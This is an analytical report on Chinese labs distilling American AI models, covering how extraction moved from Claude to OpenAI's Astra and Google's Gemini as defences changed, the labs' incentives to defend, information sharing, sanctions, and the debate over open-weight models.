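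Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) examined whether defenses against one kind of terrorist attack lead to more attacks of other kinds in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. They used quarterly records of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and allowed for one kind of attack to affect the number of others. After the introduction of metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations increased, as did other kinds of hostage-taking. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell and assassinations again increased.

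Terrorist groups, like Chinese labs, are organizations with a lasting goal and several ways to pursue it, so displacement is more likely among them than among opportunistic thieves. But a group that gives up hijacking has to learn a different kind of operation, while a distiller can send nearly the same prompt to another company's model. The results are also harder to add up for terrorism, because an assassination and a hijacking have no common unit.

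The hijacking case also has a timing problem. In February 1973, about six weeks after universal screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. Cuba had been a favorite destination for hijackers, so the agreement may have deterred some of them even without the metal detectors. For Claude and Astra, the two events whose effects need separating were three days apart.

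### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about displacement

Both companies warned about displacement before The Information reported the move to Astra. OpenAI argued in its February memo to Congress that stronger defenses at one lab were not enough, because distillers would turn to the least protected provider. Anthropic wrote later that month that "no company can solve this alone".

On October 12, according to 许, Anthropic urged other model developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to build their own defenses. It warned that distillers could otherwise switch to less protected models, and a single company's efforts could fail. 许 does not name any company that distillers had moved to, and the warning may have been a general argument rather than a description of something Anthropic had seen.

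OpenAI's version is too simple if taken literally. Open-weight models are the least protected, and many show their full reasoning to anyone who downloads them, yet Chinese labs went to great trouble to get data from Claude and GPT. They evidently cared about the teacher's quality as well as ease of access, as the choice model assumes.

The companies also had reasons to emphasize displacement. OpenAI was seeking help from Congress. Anthropic had turned away paying distillers and would be at a disadvantage if its competitors kept serving them. 许 reports Anthropic's view that the industry's incentives often favor doing nothing, because defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

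That incentive makes displacement more likely. When Anthropic turns distillers away, another provider can earn money from them by leaving its defenses unchanged. It may also fail to notice what these new customers are doing, especially if they arrive through a reseller. But being copied also harms the provider, which gives it a reason to act eventually, as OpenAI's November changes suggest.

### Four explanations of the reported shift

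Displacement is one of four possible explanations for the reported move from Claude to Astra. They can overlap, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Comparison with the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reporting changed | Accusations about OpenAI's models increase without a matching change in extraction | Explains some of the apparent order, but not the use of a new model |
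| Labs used several companies' models all along | Labs were distilling OpenAI's models before September, and Astra took over from older ones | Strong support from before September |
| Astra attracted distillers | Extraction from Astra rises as soon as customers can use it, even among labs that still have access to Claude | Fits the release on September 3 |
| Anthropic's defenses displaced distillers | Extraction from OpenAI's models rises as Claude data becomes harder to get, and includes older models | Fits the new rule of August 31 |

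#### A change in what companies disclosed

The public learned about extraction when companies chose to disclose it, which could be months later. Ruberry reported OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot 64 days after the July campaign ended. News readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI's problem began in the fall.

Claude may also have looked like the main target because Anthropic published more figures. Its count of 16 million exchanges is easier to remember than OpenAI's February accusation, which gave no count. IBTimes UK described the October allegations as resting largely on anonymous sources and statements from American AI providers, so those providers had considerable influence over what the public knew and when.

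This explanation cannot account for everything. Astra was not available before September, so if The Information's sources were right about DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two labs did start using a new teacher model. It remains uncertain whether they had used OpenAI's models less before then.

#### Several teachers from the start

DeepSeek was accused of distilling OpenAI's models long before Astra, and before Anthropic publicly accused it of distilling Claude. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, OpenAI and Microsoft both said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT. After DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers claimed that it had also used Google's Gemini. Anthropic first publicly accused DeepSeek in February 2026.

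The July campaign that OpenAI partly linked to Moonshot overlapped with Moonshot's distillation of Claude. The federal advisory accused most of the Chinese companies it named of using both Claude and GPT.

If the labs had been distilling OpenAI's models all along, they may have replaced an older GPT model with Astra. OpenAI's records, which are not public, would then show Astra's share rising from zero in September while the total taken from all OpenAI models stayed about the same.

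This explanation has the best support because much of the evidence for it predates both Anthropic's new rule and Astra. But it doesn't explain how Astra became the top target. If Claude was ahead in the summer, extraction from Claude must have fallen, extraction from OpenAI's models must have risen, or both.

#### Stronger defenses or a stronger model

Two changes three days apart could have produced that result: preserved thinking for new accounts on August 31 and Astra's release on September 3. Articles listed alongside The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* show that Astra and Fable 5.1 launched close together. On September 1, the site published a briefing on OpenAI's plan to limit Astra's cybersecurity abilities and, four hours later, another on Claude Fable 5.1 and its improved security safeguards.

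In the choice model, the risk of using Claude rose in the same week as the value of OpenAI's outputs, and both changes would push a distiller toward OpenAI. If extraction from Astra rose sharply in the second week of September, the timing alone would not show which change caused it.

Other evidence suggests that Astra's appeal played a part in the shift. The Information reported strong overall demand, with Chinese labs as one growing group of customers. A Wallstreetcn headline of September 19, linked from 许's article, said that Astra had taken a 13 percent share in two weeks, but did not name the market. Ordinary customers had not been driven away by Anthropic's defenses, so they presumably came for the model itself. Distillers seem to respond to new models too, since MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

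Distillers who had trouble with Fable 5.1 could also have gone back to an older Claude model instead of switching to OpenAI. Preserved thinking did not cover the older models. 许 names Fable 5, Opus 5 and several later models among the models with two-stage classifiers, but not Opus 4.8, which Zhipu had distilled in June. A lab that chose Astra over Opus 4.8 probably wanted a stronger teacher as well as an easier target.

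But Astra's appeal alone does not easily explain what happened next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Wallstreetcn reported in its headline that the model came close to Fable 5.1 at 40 percent lower cost. If distillers had mainly been following new models and low prices, some of them should have returned to Claude. Instead, three weeks after the release, Anthropic reported its steep fall in extraction. Anthropic's defenses are a plausible reason, though Astra may still have been the better model to distill from, and Anthropic's figure is measured from an unknown baseline.

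The companies' records could help show whether preserved thinking or Astra's appeal better explains the reported shift. Anthropic exempted older accounts from preserved thinking on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If labs with older accounts kept extracting Claude's reasoning while labs with new ones moved to OpenAI, preserved thinking would be the likely cause. If both groups moved at the same rate, Astra's appeal would be the better explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic saw more distillation among new accounts, and the labs that used them may have differed in other ways.

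OpenAI could also check whether the labs sent more requests to its older models. Labs that came because they could no longer get Claude's reasoning would probably have tried several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Labs attracted by Astra would have had little reason to send more requests to Sol, and those already using it might have sent fewer.

#### A better test in November

In September, the company with the stronger defense did not have the stronger model. In November, OpenAI combined the two in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was newer than Astra and far harder to extract reasoning from. Distillers should have moved to GPT-6.2 if they mainly wanted OpenAI's newest model, or looked elsewhere if they were avoiding strong defenses.

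Later reports suggest that defenses at one lab do push extraction to another. Reuters and The Information both linked the shift toward Google's models to stronger defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gemini 4 was also new, but the dates are farther apart than in September. Gemini 4 Carbon had launched by October 29, nearly three weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Extraction from Gemini should have risen around its launch if distillers came for the new model, and later if OpenAI's defenses sent them there. The published accounts do not date the rise, and OpenAI had also begun adding protections to the original Astra by November 20, so the evidence suggests that defenses pushed extraction to Gemini but does not settle it.

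Moonshot probably had both reasons, since Reuters' source mentioned the safeguards and the appeal of the new models. If the safeguards did slow the company's work, displacement was only partial, because the company had not fully replaced the value of the data it lost at OpenAI and Anthropic, however many tokens it collected.

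## Joint defenses by labs and governments

A lab that defends itself against distillers bears the whole burden, but its competitors share much of the benefit. If Anthropic's defenses make the next Kimi model worse, OpenAI and Google also face a weaker competitor. If the distillers move to OpenAI, OpenAI also gets their business. Each lab therefore has a reason to do less against distillation than would be best for all of them.

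### Why a lab may defend too little

Anthropic has given only a rough idea of what its defenses cost. According to 许, it gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Claude Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, each trillion would be worth $50 million. The actual amount was probably much lower, because prompts cost less than outputs and distillers mostly used cheaper Claude models.

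In an invented example, labs A and B have equally good models, and a distiller pays 40 a year for access, split equally if neither lab defends itself. The model the distiller trains costs each lab 40 in lost sales. A defense costs 10, and extraction stops only if both labs have one.

| Situation | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab defends | −20 | −20 |
| Only A defends | −50 | 0 |
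| Both labs defend | −10 | −10 |

Both labs do better if both defend against distillation than if neither does. But once one lab defends, the other does even better by leaving its models open to distillation and taking all the distiller's money.

The result changes if the distilled model does more damage. With lost sales of 60 each, B would lose 20 by staying open and only 10 by joining A. A would still be worse off if it went first and B didn't follow. The labs would then mainly need confidence that the others will act, rather than the rule or penalty they need in the first case.

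Anthropic went first anyway, for reasons the example leaves out. A defense can keep the best skills of a lab's models from being copied even if the distiller switches to another lab's model. Anthropic also worries about the misuse of distilled models, a concern its sales don't reflect. It may also have expected other labs to follow. 许 reports that Anthropic published its methods partly to show the industry that an effective defense was feasible.

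### What the labs and the government share

The main channel between the labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The forum announced a general information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists potential threat actors, methods of attack and technical indicators as examples of what members exchange. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the forum to share information about distillation, citing people familiar with the matter.

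Amazon and Meta are also members of the Frontier Model Forum, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony by the forum's executive director. Having Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the forum is useful because proxy services also reach Claude through cloud platforms. But the testimony does not list xAI, whose Grok models were among those named in the September federal advisory.

There is little public evidence of what the sharing has achieved. Alibaba's spring campaign against Claude, Moonshot's exchanges with Claude between May and July, and the July campaign against OpenAI all came after Bloomberg's report. Sharing evidently did not prevent large-scale extraction, though it may have helped the companies find it sooner.

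Antitrust law may also limit what competitors tell each other. According to FDD (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law. They made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and FDD says this has left AI companies cautious. A list of stolen cards should be fairly safe to share, but a record of how much a large customer buys, and at what price, would be more sensitive, even though unusual volume is one sign of distillation.

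Sharing information can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly identifies a reseller as a front for distillers and other labs act on the warning, the reseller's honest customers could lose access to several labs' models at once. The labs would need a way to correct shared information, and customers would need a way to appeal.

On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" by October 3. The partnerships were to help secure advanced AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks". They could involve shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, and joint security research that companies could not undertake alone.

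Government intelligence could fill a gap in what labs know. A lab sees the requests that reach its own models, while an intelligence agency may learn who ordered them or what happened to the answers. But the memorandum doesn't require labs to join a partnership, or agencies to publish which companies did and what the partnerships achieved.

It also does not set a common standard for verifying customers or proxy services. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written their own rules for resellers, so a proxy service can look for the provider or cloud platform with the weakest checks.

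### Sanctions and blacklisting

The harshest measure under discussion is adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Suppliers need a license to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department often reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026), which relayed the underlying Reuters report, dated the approval to 2025, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations of February 2026.

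After the White House accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies that distilled American models on an industrial scale. Noqta's *White House Accuses Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic's Fable Model* (2026), which quoted the warning, noted that sanctions could hurt Moonshot's business and its chip purchases but could not recall the weights Moonshot had already released.

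By October 20, the United States had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and had recently sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged "theft of trade secrets", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected to both measures. Xinhua did not name the sanctioned companies or mention distillation, so it is unclear whether the sanctions were a response to it.

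In late November, the Commerce Department added the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List. The stated reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). None of the seven was an AI lab accused of distillation. Coverage through early December described blacklisting DeepSeek or Moonshot for distillation only as a threat.

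A listing might not reduce extraction. Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies, so a listing would mainly add restrictions on other trade, including chips, and a lab with fewer chips would have more reason to distill.

### The case against broad restrictions

Jensen Huang's July 24 letter is the best-known statement of the opposing case, though it is mostly about open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight models lower costs and keep customers from depending on a single provider. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the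 attackers'.

The letter's one paragraph on distillation describes it as a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models. It also describes "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. Since the law does not clearly define distillation, a company could sign the letter without taking a position on whether Moonshot had broken the law.

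That helps explain why the letter drew such broad support. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy, counts more than 270 signers by August 3, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. The other five members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed. OpenAI evidently saw no conflict between supporting the letter and acting against distillers.

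Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, also warned that scrutiny of open models could lead to safety rules that established companies would use to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Researchers have a related concern, because legitimate and illegitimate distillation use the same technique. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, said the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry", as quoted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

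A law against training on another company's outputs would cover not only Moonshot but also a university group that trained a small model on a few thousand Claude answers to study how reasoning develops. A law against using false identities or stolen cards to collect those outputs would not apply to the group if it used its own account. This narrower law would also be easier to enforce, because a lab can often prove that an account was fraudulent without knowing what happened to the answers.

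Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on July 27 in a statement Anthropic published. He said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He said banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government could gain military superiority through AI. He wanted tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

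Amodei agreed that targeted legal and commercial frameworks were the right response to distillation. He disagreed more sharply about safety, doubting that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wider access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defense could take years to deploy. He wanted tests to decide such questions before a model's release.

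His proposals would also protect Anthropic's business, though he denied that this was his aim. But Anthropic and the letter's signers disagree less about distillation than the dispute suggests. Both accept a narrow rule against improper extraction that would not restrict ordinary distillation or open-weight models.

#### China's warning

China objects even to measures that target only the accused companies. On July 27, its commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response to the threatened sanctions, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). On September 9, the day after the federal advisory, it warned of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

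The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry repeated its July charge of a double standard, saying that American companies also distilled Chinese models. Supporters of the crackdown can answer that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use theirs to train competing models.

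Still, the warning could influence American policy. The administration had already delayed DeepSeek's listing to protect relations with Beijing, and the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. When the ministry objected to the October measures, it again promised a response but announced no specific countermeasure.

### Which measures would stop distillers from moving

A joint defense can reduce displacement if it simultaneously makes several good teacher models harder to use. The measures discussed so far differ in how well they would do this.

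| Measure | Effect on movement between American providers | What distillers could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of fraudulent accounts | Makes it harder to use the same network elsewhere | New accounts, and providers that don't take part |
| Similar protection of reasoning at all leading labs | Removes much of the reason to switch | Final answers and open-weight models |
| Common checks on resellers | Closes routes to several models at once | Stolen access keys and transcripts sold by data vendors |
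| Sanctions on a particular lab | Apply whichever American model the lab distilled | Resellers that hide the lab's identity, and open-weight models |
| A ban on American use of Chinese models | None directly | All existing sources |

The most promising joint defense seems to be for the major labs to protect their models' reasoning in similar ways, especially if resellers are also checked. OpenAI's November changes brought its defenses closer to Anthropic's, and the reported move to Gemini suggests that Google needs to do the same. Small providers matter less because a distiller gains little from a model much weaker than its own.

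Sharing account details would support these measures but could not replace them, because proxy services can open new accounts faster than the labs can trace the old ones. Sanctions have the advantage of still applying when a Chinese lab switches providers, but they depend on proof of who was behind the accounts, and outsiders cannot check that part of the labs' evidence.

No agreement among closed providers would cover open-weight models. Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August, according to Caixin Global, so anyone who has downloaded it can generate training data without an account that Meta could ban. The letter's signers want more such models, and each strong one would give distillers another substitute for closed models. But a lab that has to switch to open models will learn less than it would from Claude or Astra, as long as the best open models trail the best closed ones.

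Amodei's proposed safety tests would address the danger of distilled models more directly, because they would apply to a model however it got its abilities. But he acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's cooperation.
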